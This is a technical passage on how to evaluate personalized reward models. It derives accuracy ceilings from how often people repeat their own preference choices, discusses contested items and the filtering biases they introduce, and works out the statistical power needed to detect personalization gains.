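If a user picks the option they actually prefer with probability p = 0.9, they repeat their choice with probability a = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model can still predict 90% of their choices. Agreement is lower because either of the user's two answers can be a slip, while the model is wrong only when the one answer it has to predict is a slip.

In practice p varies from item to item, and the evaluator knows only the average agreement, ā. Let m = 2p − 1 measure how firmly the user leans on an item, from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for a choice they always repeat. Then ā = (1 + E[m²])/2 and the ceiling is (1 + E[m])/2, where E is the average over items. Because m lies between 0 and 1, E[m] is at least E[m²] and at most √E[m²], so

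ā ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2ā − 1)) / 2

If users repeat their own choices 82% of the time on average, the best possible model can predict between 82% and 90% of their choices. The limit is 90% if the noise is spread evenly, so that users pick their preferred option with probability 0.9 on every item. The limit is 82% if all the noise comes from items where users choose at random. For example, a user who always repeats their choice on 64% of items and flips a coin on the other 36% agrees with themselves 64 + 18 = 82% of the time, and no model can predict more than 82% of their choices.

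Asking a third time would not separate these two cases, because the chance that all three answers match also depends only on E[m²]. A fourth answer would separate them only slightly, with all four matching on 65.6% of items in the first case and 68.5% in the second.

The same inequality gives the minimum retest agreement needed for a model to truly reach accuracy A, which is A² + (1 − A)². LoRe's faulty code produced an accuracy of 98%, which would have required people to repeat at least 96% of their choices. The 83.0% that Xu and colleagues measured for seen Chatbot Arena users requires at least 72%.

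A similar square root applies to ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines a ceiling as the correlation between a perfect predictor and people's ratings, and shows that the square of this ceiling estimates the correlation between a first and a second round of ratings. If the two rounds correlate at 0.64, a perfect predictor would correlate with either round at 0.8.

### What the repeats have to be like

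The derivation assumes that the two answers are independent, the user doesn't remember the first one, and they haven't really changed their mind. Memory makes people look more consistent than they are, which raises the apparent ceiling. A longer gap between the answers reduces this problem but allows more time for tastes to change. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues reviewed research on human labeling of text and found two studies that compared different gaps. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew, which could reflect fading memory, changing opinions or both.

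People can also get better at a task. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared the same people's labels from before and after a large job identifying social influence techniques. Their average agreement with themselves was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the changes may have been corrections, and treating those as noise would make the ceiling too low.

The position of the responses also affects how consistent people appear. Someone who picks the left-hand response whenever they are unsure will seem consistent if the responses stay in the same positions when the comparison is repeated. *Robots in the City* (2026) measured this effect in two language models that played city residents and chose between pairs of street images. The models repeated 81% and 82% of their choices when the images stayed in place, but 74% and 75% when the images swapped sides. A reward model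 that scores each response separately can't use position, so its ceiling should be estimated from repeated comparisons with the order randomized.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a consistency check that doesn't require repeating questions. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C. Memory is less of a problem because each question is new. But random answers to the three comparisons would satisfy this rule 75% of the time, so a 75% pass rate is no evidence of consistency. The check is also uninformative on PRISM, where researchers derive comparisons from numerical ratings, because ratings from a single turn can never break the rule, however careless they are.

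### Retests of preferences between chatbot responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the most direct measurement, though it is small. 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column of the table applies the inequality above to the results.

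| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Retest agreement | Implied accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 73.9% to 84.6% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 58.6% to 70.8% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68.0% to 80.0% |

With only 75 repeats, the 95% interval for overall agreement is about 57% to 78%, even if repeats by the same person are treated as independent, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 57% to 87%. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but a gap that size could occur by chance in a sample this small.

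Two features of the design affect the estimate in opposite directions. Participants could answer "about the same", and moving from a slight preference to a tie apparently counted as inconsistent, so a forced choice might have shown more consistency. The researchers had also selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, which should be easier to judge consistently than ordinary pairs.

Participants in PRISM sometimes entered the same prompt more than once, which created accidental repeats. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same participant had scored nearly identical responses to nearly identical prompts. (RLHF is the usual name for training a chatbot on human judgments.) In 136 of these pairs, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

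In 44 of the 136 cases where scores differed by at least 15 points, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. For example, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because they were drawn only from those where the scores differed.

Neither figure can be converted into a ceiling for comparisons. A participant who rated every response 20 points lower on a second occasion would look inconsistent but still prefer the same responses. PRISM participants also rated responses side by side, so a response may have scored lower because it appeared next to better ones.

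After talking with four models, participants in *PRISM-X* rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and also ranked the models. Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into a ranking, which had the same top model as the explicit ranking in 68.8% of trials. This figure compares two reports about the same conversations, so it isn't retest agreement. They use it as a ceiling for simulated users. GPT-4o, simulating each participant, picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time when it read the participant's own conversations and 32.3% when it held its own conversations.

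Participants answered both questions in the same sitting about the same conversations, so this is not a retest. They could remember their first answer, and a misreading would affect both answers alike, which inflates agreement. Answers in the two formats can also differ when the preference hasn't changed, which lowers agreement. Chance agreement is 25% with four models, not 50%, so the 68.8% can't go into the formula for two responses. Its closeness to the 68.0% from the three-day retest is a coincidence.

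In the same analysis, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.57. This statistic is easier to compare with pairwise choices because, if there were no ties, it means the two measures put a pair of models in the same order (1 + 0.57)/2 = 78.5% of the time.

### Larger retests of other judgments

Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and then label the same items again two weeks later. People gave the same label 74.2% of the time, with task averages from 69.2% to 80.5%. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier labelers disagreed, so consistency on ordinary items is probably higher. Their review found only 56 papers that reported how well people agreed with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

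The largest retest concerns films. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, analyzed 6,299 new ratings by 306 users of a movie site, all for films that the same users had rated before. They use the repeats to estimate what recommender researchers call the magic barrier, the smallest typical error that any model could achieve:

B = √(average variance of a user's repeated ratings of the same item)

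A model that knew each user's average rating of each film would still have an error of B, the barrier. Said and Bellogín treat any error below the barrier as a sign that the model is fitting noise. But their procedure underestimates the barrier, because it computes the variance of two ratings r₁ and r₂ as (r₁ − r₂)²/4, half the standard unbiased estimate of (r₁ − r₂)²/2. If the two ratings are independent, the true barrier is about 1.4 times their estimate. No comparable estimate exists for PRISM, so we can't tell how close the typical error of 23.3 points that Raj reached there is to the best possible.

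Consistency also depends on which responses people compare. In *Compare without Despair* (2024), Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta showed raters five different pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, always from the same two models. Raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. Each pair contained new text, so a rater could reasonably switch models. Raters were more consistent on articles where the two models' summaries were easier to tell apart.

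The ceiling therefore depends on which comparisons are used. Dropping pairs with nearly equal ratings, as in one version of PRISM, should raise it.

### Simulated users

PersonalLLM's users are perfectly consistent by construction, so the accuracy ceiling is 100%. This higher ceiling explains some of the gap between accuracies above 90% on PersonalLLM and just above 60% on PRISM.

Dong and colleagues also list P-SOUPS as perfectly consistent, and mark Reddit TL;DR as unknown. The P-SOUPS rating is an assumption, since GPT-4 made the judgments and language models do not always give the same judgment twice. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), between 16.5% and 36.3% of judgments by simulated personas changed when the order of the two responses was reversed.

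Dong and colleagues also suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based on a survey research guideline that a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 is desirable. Alpha measures how closely answers to different questions in a questionnaire agree, not how often people repeat a choice, so an alpha of 0.9 does not translate into a 90% ceiling.

### Normalized accuracy

Dividing a model's accuracy by the ceiling gives its normalized accuracy:

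normalized accuracy = accuracy / accuracy ceiling

A model with 65% accuracy and a ceiling of 80% has a normalized accuracy of 81%. This makes results on noisy and clean datasets easier to compare, but it flatters weak models, because a coin flip would score 50/80 = 62.5%. Subtracting chance from both numbers avoids the problem:

(accuracy − 0.5) / (accuracy ceiling − 0.5)

On this measure, the coin flip scores zero and the 65% model scores 50%, which is half of the possible improvement over guessing.

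Because the ceiling is uncertain, the same model can look nearly perfect or merely decent. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences for people absent from its training data. Its normalized accuracy would be 98% with the retest agreement of 73.9% as the ceiling, apparently leaving almost nothing to learn, but 86% with the upper limit of 84.6%. The 98% figure is correct only if all the inconsistency comes from items on which people are equally likely to choose either option, though it is the more tempting one because it needs no formula.

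High normalized accuracy doesn't show that personalization works, since a population model can reach the ceiling by itself if users want the same things. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between the accuracy of a population model and the consistency of individual users. With the accuracy ceiling as the upper end of that gap, the share that a personalized model closes is

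(A_pers − A_pop) / (accuracy ceiling − A_pop)

In the PRISM results from Cai and colleagues, the population model scored 64.4% and the personalized model 64.9%. If PRISM's ceiling were 68%, the personalized model would have closed 14% of the gap between the population model and the ceiling; if it were 80%, only 3%. Both ceilings come from ten people in a different study, so neither share is an estimate for PRISM. But the difference between them shows how much the assessment of the personalized model depends on the ceiling, which nobody has measured for PRISM.

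### Why each user needs their own ceiling

Dividing a model's accuracy by the average ceiling can misidentify which user it serves worse. Suppose one user's ceiling is 95% and another's is 65%, for an average of 80%, and a model predicts 76% of the first user's choices and 64% of the second's. Dividing by the average ceiling gives 95% for the first user and 80% for the second, which makes the second user look worse served. Dividing by each user's own ceiling gives 80% and 98%, so the model is close to its limit for the second user and still has a good deal to learn about the first.

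It is less clear how much real people differ in consistency. In Abercrombie and colleagues' retest, individuals agreed with their own earlier labels between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points, so much of the spread may not reflect real differences between people. But everyone in that retest labeled the same items, whereas PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. A participant whose prompts drew four nearly identical answers would have a lower ceiling than an equally careful participant whose prompts drew four different ones.

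Individual ceilings are hard to estimate. With 20 repeated comparisons, a person's measured agreement with themselves has a standard error of about ten percentage points. A user who chooses at random will have measured agreement below 50% in about 40% of such tests, and the formula then requires the square root of a negative number. Estimates are more stable if each person's is pulled towards the group average, more strongly for people with fewer repeats.

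Said and Bellogín try to identify inconsistent users without having them rate anything twice. They measure how much a person's ratings vary among items that share a feature, such as films of the same genre, and report that this variation is related to the person's own magic barrier. They could check the relationship on only one dataset. Particular tastes could also be counted as noise, since a person may consistently love one comedy and hate another.

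### Noise or no settled preference

All these calculations treat p as fixed for a given person and comparison. On that view, inconsistency is noise that averages out over enough choices. A reanalysis of PRISM in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives this view some support. It found that participants differed stably in how much weight they gave to several features of a response, especially its length, so a person's tendencies can be stable even when their individual choices vary.

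But averaging needs more data than most people provide. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per participant, too few to estimate these weights well. Information about the individual improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 points, while a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

On the opposing view, many choices have no settled preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. They classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases as answers without an opinion, including the ratings of "Hi there!", and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a participant gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply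 could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses and then explained why. In four trials per participant, the explanation page showed the rejected response as if it were the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Wu argues that averaging removes random errors but not preferences created by wording or presentation.

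The swap experiment weakens one piece of evidence in *PRISM-X* that people's preferences are stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of what they wanted from AI that they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still fitted. If people can mistake a response they just rejected for the one they chose, they might also accept an old statement that no longer guides their choices. However, the swap experiment doesn't measure retest agreement, since nobody judged the same pair twice. People may also miss a swap because they barely remember an unfamiliar text.

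Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is not random, because less consistent people tend to rate prompts as less harmful. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average. Random answers could produce the same gap, because they average about 50 on a 100-point scale. If careful raters put most prompts well above 50, people who answer at random will look lenient.

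The two views partly overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They object to treating a choice as a weak preference when the person has no preference or when the choice depends on the wording or order of the options.

If a user's inconsistency is noise, the target score for a model is the highest accuracy that this inconsistency allows. For example, if a user makes their usual choice on an item 60% of the time, the best a model can do is always predict that choice, which gives an expected accuracy of 60% on that item.

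If a user chooses based on how the responses are presented, the ceiling is no longer a reliable target. For example, a user who always picks the response on the left will have a retest agreement of 50% when positions are randomized, so the ceiling will also be 50%. But a model given the positions could predict every choice without learning anything that would help it write a better answer. On this view, the target should be accuracy on comparisons where the user's choice stays the same after repetition, rewording and a change of order. For the other comparisons, the best prediction is a probability near 50%.

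Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting answers that don't reflect a preference, but they say it is not yet known whether this improves reward models. A single retest is also a weak filter. For the user who flips a coin on 36% of items, keeping only the items with two matching answers would still retain half of the coin flips. These would make up 22% of the remaining items, and the ceiling would rise from 82% to only 89%. Slips that pass the filter can also look like disagreement between users.

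An experiment could help separate the two views by showing the same people some pairs again unchanged and others with the order swapped or the prompt reworded. Pure noise would lower agreement equally for both sets of pairs, while preferences that depend on presentation would lower it more for the altered pairs. The three-day retest repeated pairs without rewording them, and PluriHarms varied the wording without repeating any prompt exactly, so neither allows that comparison.

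## Contested and consensus items

Information about the user helps most on contested items, meaning prompts and pairs of responses on which users' stable preferences differ. On consensus items nearly everyone prefers the same response, so there is little to gain. An overall average mixes the two. If q is the share of test comparisons on contested items, then

gain = q · (gain on contested items) + (1 − q) · (gain on consensus items)

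Suppose 20% of items are contested, and a personalized model gains 10 points on those and loses 1 point on the rest. Its overall score rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Reporting only this average would obscure both a large benefit and a small, widespread loss. Such losses are plausible because a few careless answers from a user can lead the model to override a preference that everyone shares.

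Small average gains are therefore ambiguous. The 0.7-point gain that Cai and colleagues found for new PRISM users could be 7 points on a tenth of the items and nothing elsewhere, or 0.7 points on every item, which would suggest a better general model. An average of zero is ambiguous too. If 20% of items are contested, a gain of 8 points on those items cancels a loss of 2 points on the rest. Such cancellation probably doesn't explain the null result of Eldagla and colleagues on Community Alignment, because their user terms were too small to change many predictions.

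### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues measured how often users disagreed in three datasets and compared this with the gains from personalization. They counted the items on which any user differed from the others, and those on which at least 30% of users differed from the majority. The accuracies below are for their largest training sets, and the personalized model learns an embedding for each user.

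| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Items with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Items with strong disagreement | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Population model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Personalized model | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Gain | 37 points | 14 points | 4 points |

They attribute the gains to the room for personalization, which is the gap between the population model's accuracy and users' consistency with themselves. If simulated users are perfectly consistent, the gap is 51 points on P-SOUPS, of which the personalized model closed 73%, and 26 points on PersonalLLM, of which it closed 54%. Nobody has measured how consistent the TL;DR labelers are, so the gap there is unknown. If a perfect model could predict 90% of their choices, the gap would be 26 points, the same as on PersonalLLM, but the gain on TL;DR was less than a third of the gain on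 PersonalLLM.

One reason is that this gap also includes the population model's mistakes, which a better population model could correct. On TL;DR, the majority's choice matched each labeler's choice 81% to 87% of the time, so a population model that always predicted the majority's choice would score far above 64%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because each labeler's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people flipped coins, each would match the majority of the five 69% of the time.

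The gains are larger on datasets where more items have any disagreement. They do not rise with the share of items that have strong disagreement, which is higher on TL;DR than on PersonalLLM. Three datasets are too few to establish a relationship, and both shares depend on the number of judges. If 10% of people dissent on every item, a panel of five will have some disagreement on 41% of items and a panel of eight on 57%.

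Disagreement between users makes a gain from personalization possible but doesn't guarantee one. On P-SOUPS, where almost every item is contested, GPO scored 51% and a model that received the user's ID in the prompt scored 50%, no better than guessing.

### Labeling items

When several people have judged the same pair of responses, the evaluator can label the pair by the share of votes for the less popular response, for example by calling it contested if that share is at least 30%. The Community Alignment dataset allows this for the prompts that at least ten people judged. But each annotator picked only the best of four responses and did not rank the other three, so a pair gets votes only from annotators who picked one of its two responses. If ten annotators spread their choices evenly, each pair gets only about five votes.

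Most items in most datasets have a single judge, and in PRISM every prompt does. An evaluator can restrict the analysis to items that several people judged, such as the overlapping subset in Community Alignment. The evaluator can also train a model on that subset to predict disagreement from the text, test it on held-out items from the subset, and then apply it to items with one judge.

Language models can also predict disagreement directly. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used them to filter Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five response pairs, then asked GPT-4o-mini whether reasonable people could disagree about the responses. Its answers matched the researchers' labels 83% of the time. Five language models then judged each remaining pair in both orders, and the researchers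 dropped pairs on which all five agreed. The last two steps kept 1,338 of these users' 10,092 pairs on Chatbot Arena and 16,705 of 52,580 on PRISM.

Disagreement among language models may not reflect disagreement among people. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. In English, the models' answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. If models used as judges show the same tendency, they may all prefer the same response in a pair that divides people, and the filter would then drop that pair. They may also disagree about two responses so similar that hardly anyone has a preference.

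The filtering also put one of the baselines at a disadvantage. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five judges, and Ryan and colleagues later tested it as a judge without user information. Dropping the pairs on which it agreed with the other four left pairs that were likely to be hard for it. This baseline scored 56.7% on Chatbot Arena and 54.4% on PRISM.

A fine-tuned population model did much better on the same pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 68.3% on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM, while three personalized methods (GPO, VPL and PAL) scored between 54% and 58%. The population model had an advantage because it was trained on the unfiltered data. But if users had been evenly and firmly divided on these pairs, more data would not have raised its accuracy far above 50% unless the prompts revealed what kind of person was asking, so many of the pairs left after filtering were probably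 not evenly contested.

### When slips look like disagreement

Filtering on people's actual votes has a different problem, because it can keep items on which users differ only by mistake. Suppose two users have identical preferences, and each independently picks the wrong response 15% of the time. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of items. A filter that keeps items with differing votes would therefore retain about a quarter of the data. Every population model would score exactly 50% on those items, because each item has one vote for each response. Even a perfect personalized model would average 50%, so the filtered data would look like a very hard test of personalization.

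Larger panels don't automatically solve this. If ten people with identical preferences each independently err on 15% of items, at least one will dissent on 80% of items and at least three on 18%.

Mistakes and close calls alone could explain the TL;DR figures. If five labelers with identical tastes judged every pair, they might choose at random on the 42% of pairs that are too close to call and make mistakes 3.6% of the time on the others. They would then show some disagreement on 49% of pairs and strong disagreement on 27%, and each would match the majority 85% of the time. All three numbers fit what Dong and colleagues report. The real labelers may well differ in taste, but these measures can't establish that they do.

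A filter that keeps items on which users' votes differ catches both slips and real differences in preference. Suppose two users have opposite preferences on 20% of items (the contested items) and identical preferences on the rest (the consensus items), and each votes against their own preference 15% of the time on both kinds of item. Their votes differ on 74.5% of the contested items and 25.5% of the consensus items, so only 42% of the items that pass the filter are contested. The table compares a personalized model that knows both users' preferences with the best possible population model.

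| Test comparisons | Personalized | Population | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 85.0% | 78.0% | 7.0 points |
| Truly contested items | 85.0% | 50.0% | 35.0 |
| Items where votes differed, scored on the same votes | 69.8% | 50.0% | 19.8 |
| Items where votes differed, scored on new votes | 85.0% | 70.2% | 14.8 |

Using the same votes to pick the items and to score the models lowers both accuracies and inflates the gain on the selected items from 14.8 points to 19.8. Evaluators can avoid this by using separate votes. With ten judges per item, for example, they can label the item with five people's votes and test the models only on the other five people's choices. Items that passed the filter because of a slip then lower the average gain but don't bias it. The 14.8 points are 42% of the 35-point gain on contested items, because the other 58% of the selected items add nothing.

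Separate votes don't show how many of the selected items are truly contested. For that, some people have to judge the same pair twice. An even split in votes can come from two firm camps or from people choosing at random, as noted earlier. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one-off votes can't separate these cases from a third, in which people have no preference but must pick something. Repeated judgments reveal how much of the disagreement is stable:

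D_between − D_within = τ / 2

D_between is the probability that two different people disagree about a pair of responses, and D_within is the probability that one person gives different answers about the same pair on two occasions. For each person, m is the probability of choosing the first response minus the probability of choosing the second. The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across people. It ranges from 0, when everyone has the same m, to 1, when half of people always choose the first response and the other half always choose the second.

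If everyone has the same preferences but answers against them 15% of the time, two random people disagree 25.5% of the time. One person asked the same question twice contradicts themselves equally often, so τ is zero. If the population is instead split into two equal camps with opposite preferences, two random people disagree half the time, while each person still contradicts themselves 25.5% of the time. τ is twice this 24.5-point gap, or 0.49. The TL;DR labelers disagreed with one another 28% of the time, but without repeated judgments from the same people, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.56.

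If people remembered their first answers, repeating the questions would make disagreement look more stable than it is. Repeats also can't separate random choice from hidden indifference. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain or declare a tie does separate them, and that a full answer needs both kinds of data, repeated answers and abstentions or ties.

Labeling individual items this way takes a lot of data. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 pairs of repeated judgments to sort one item correctly with 95% probability when its true value is 0.1 from the cutoff. The guarantee is conservative, and far fewer pairs were enough in their simulations, but the simulations still used 512 ordinary votes per item along with up to 64 repeats. It is more realistic to collect a few repeats on many items and estimate the average persistent disagreement across them.

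### Benchmarks made of contested pairs

Simulated users avoid the problem of slips because the experimenter knows their preferences. The best-known example is in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VPL. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and created simulated users who each judge responses by only one of these qualities. In the two-user version, they removed every pair of responses on which the users agreed or were undecided, which left about 4,000 pairs.

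If a benchmark keeps only pairs on which two users disagree, and both users judge every pair, a population model can't score above 50%. Any higher score must come from information about the user, so the benchmark is a clean test of whether a method can tell the two users apart. But the share of contested pairs, q, is 100% by construction, so the score doesn't measure how often the difference between users would matter, or whether the method does worse on the consensus pairs that the researchers removed.

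The four-user version removes only unanimous pairs. *CoPL* (2025) notes that this allows partial agreement between users and leaves a larger, more varied set. A population model that always picks the more popular response would score 75% on pairs that split three to one and 50% on pairs that split two to two. The 61.5% reported earlier for VPL on four simulated users is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of splits. On the real users' pairs that Ryan and colleagues selected, VPL trailed the fine-tuned population model by 13 points on Chatbot Arena and 6 on PRISM.

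*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) selects for disagreement in both its prompts and its responses. Its PRISM experiment keeps 2,262 prompts that the researchers judged inherently controversial and pairs responses with contrasting characteristics. GPT-4o chooses between the responses while role-playing PRISM participants, using the traits they reported. The results can show that a method distinguishes these simulated participants when the answers contrast strongly, but real participants may disagree less often and over smaller differences.

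Personalized RewardBench is designed to hold general quality constant and vary only how well a response suits the user. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions from an existing dataset in which each question comes with a rubric, a list of points that the person asking wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to follow the rubric and another to avoid it. Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers had the model rewrite those with problems.

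The chosen responses fit the rubric much better than the rejected ones, with averages of 4.84 to 4.93 versus 1.44 to 1.49, depending on the subject area. The gap in general quality was smaller. Helpfulness averaged 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen responses and 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones, and the chosen responses also rated higher for factual accuracy and relevance in every subject area.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in any subject area, 75.94%, without any information about the user. Ma and colleagues present this score as evidence that leading models struggle with personalization, but a model would score 75% if it recognized the generally better response in half the pairs and guessed on the rest.

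Models given the true rubrics reach near-perfect accuracy, so the errors they make without them come from not knowing what the user wanted. Inferring this from a user's history is harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy. Using a separate model to first predict the rubric from the history usually restored accuracy and often raised it above the level without any history.

These pairs may not be contested, because nobody checked whether a different user would prefer the rejected response. Many people who asked the same question might want the same points covered. A stricter design would take two users who asked the same question but had different rubrics, write one response for each, and test both users on that pair. If each user prefers the response written for them, a population model would score exactly 50%, even if one response were better written.

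### From benchmark scores to ordinary use

A score on contested items gives only one of the three quantities needed to predict the overall gain. The other two are the share of contested items in ordinary use and the change in accuracy on consensus items. If personalization gains G points on contested items and loses L points on consensus items, it raises average accuracy only when

q > L / (G + L)

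If personalization raises scores by 10 points on contested items and lowers them by 1 point on consensus items, the average score improves only when contested items make up more than 9% of the total. If the loss on consensus items is 3 points, the threshold rises to 23%. A benchmark that removes consensus items can't detect this loss, so evaluators should report a separate result for a random sample of ordinary comparisons.

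The filtering by Ryan and colleagues gives a very rough idea of how much q can vary. It kept 13% of the pairs from eligible users on Chatbot Arena and 32% on PRISM, whose participants wrote many prompts about values or controversies. If q equaled those shares, a gain of 10 points on contested items and a loss of 1 on the others would average +0.5 points on Chatbot Arena and +2.5 on PRISM. But the shares depend on which pairs language models classified as debatable, and the filter may have dropped some suitable pairs because their users had too few pairs left.

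The share of contested items also depends on how the responses were written. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot offers only secular answers, people's choices between them can't reveal this difference. In their tests, only 15% of sets of four responses produced by ordinary sampling included at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

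Responses generated for diversity will contain more contested pairs than users normally see, so a gain measured on them may overstate how much better a personalized model would predict everyday choices. Testing on a chatbot's usual responses can instead understate the benefit of personalization. If the chatbot never offers the answer some users want, the test will show little disagreement and little benefit, even though those users would gain from a policy that could write that answer.

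The value of q also differs between people. Questions about software errors are among the most common on Chatbot Arena, and someone who asks little else may rarely see a contested pair. Even a large gain on contested items would hardly change that person's average accuracy, while a loss on consensus items would affect almost every comparison.

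## Statistical power with few comparisons per user

Even a large effect on one person is hard to measure, because each person supplies so few test comparisons. The 38 Chatbot Arena users that Xu and colleagues studied had about 15 each. If a model's true accuracy for such a user is 63%, its measured accuracy on 15 comparisons has a standard error (the typical distance from the true value) of

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 15) = 0.125

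or about 12 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 39% to 87%. It includes both a model that does worse than guessing and one that is nearly always right.

The usual formula can also be badly wrong in samples this small. If the model predicts all 15 choices correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, as though its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 80% to 100%. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

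### Two models on the same comparisons

An evaluator can compare two models without knowing either one's accuracy precisely, because only their disagreements affect the gain. As before, the personalized model corrects a of the population model's errors and introduces b new ones. If the two models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

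z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With few disagreements, evaluators should use exact coin-flip probabilities instead. If the personalized model wins all five disagreements, the two-sided probability of such a result is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.3%, and with six out of six it is 3.1%. A user on whom the models disagree fewer than six times therefore can't produce a significant result. If the models disagree on 20% of comparisons, 94% of users with 15 test comparisons will have fewer than six disagreements.

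Pairing makes the comparison more precise. Let d be the share of comparisons on which exactly one model is right, and δ the gain. Each comparison contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gain, so with n independent comparisons

standard error of the gain = √((d − δ²) / n)

Suppose the two models' accuracies are 65% and 63%. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 46% of comparisons. Real models tend to fail on the same hard cases, and if they disagree on only 20%, the variance of the estimated gain falls by more than half. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis because it achieves this reduction and requires no extra data when both models have answered the same questions.

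### How many comparisons a gain requires

Power is the probability that a test detects a gain of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Substituting the formula above and solving for n gives

n = 7.84 (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.2, a 2-point gain needs about 3,900 independent comparisons. Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

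| Gain to detect | Models disagree on 5% | Models disagree on 10% | Models disagree on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | not possible | 70 | 150 |

Detecting the 0.7-point gain that Cai and colleagues measured for new PRISM users would take about 32,000 comparisons if the models disagreed on 20% of them, or 8,000 if they disagreed on 5%. Readers can do this calculation when a paper reports the disagreement rate, d, along with the gain.

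The formula implies that a test on a single user can detect almost no gains of interest. If the two models disagree on 20% of comparisons (d = 0.2), the smallest gain that 50 comparisons can detect is about 16.5 points. With 15 comparisons, the gain would have to be 26 points, which is impossible because it can't exceed the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagree.

Evaluators who ignore the pairing will overestimate how many comparisons they need. Treating 65% and 63% as accuracies on unrelated test sets gives about 9,000 comparisons for each model instead of 3,900. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses that unpaired formula by default, but also has a simulation mode in which some items are hard for both models.

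Miller's version of the formula adds terms for models whose answers vary from one run to the next. These terms matter for a language model acting as judge, but not for a reward model that always gives a response the same score. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of taking one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

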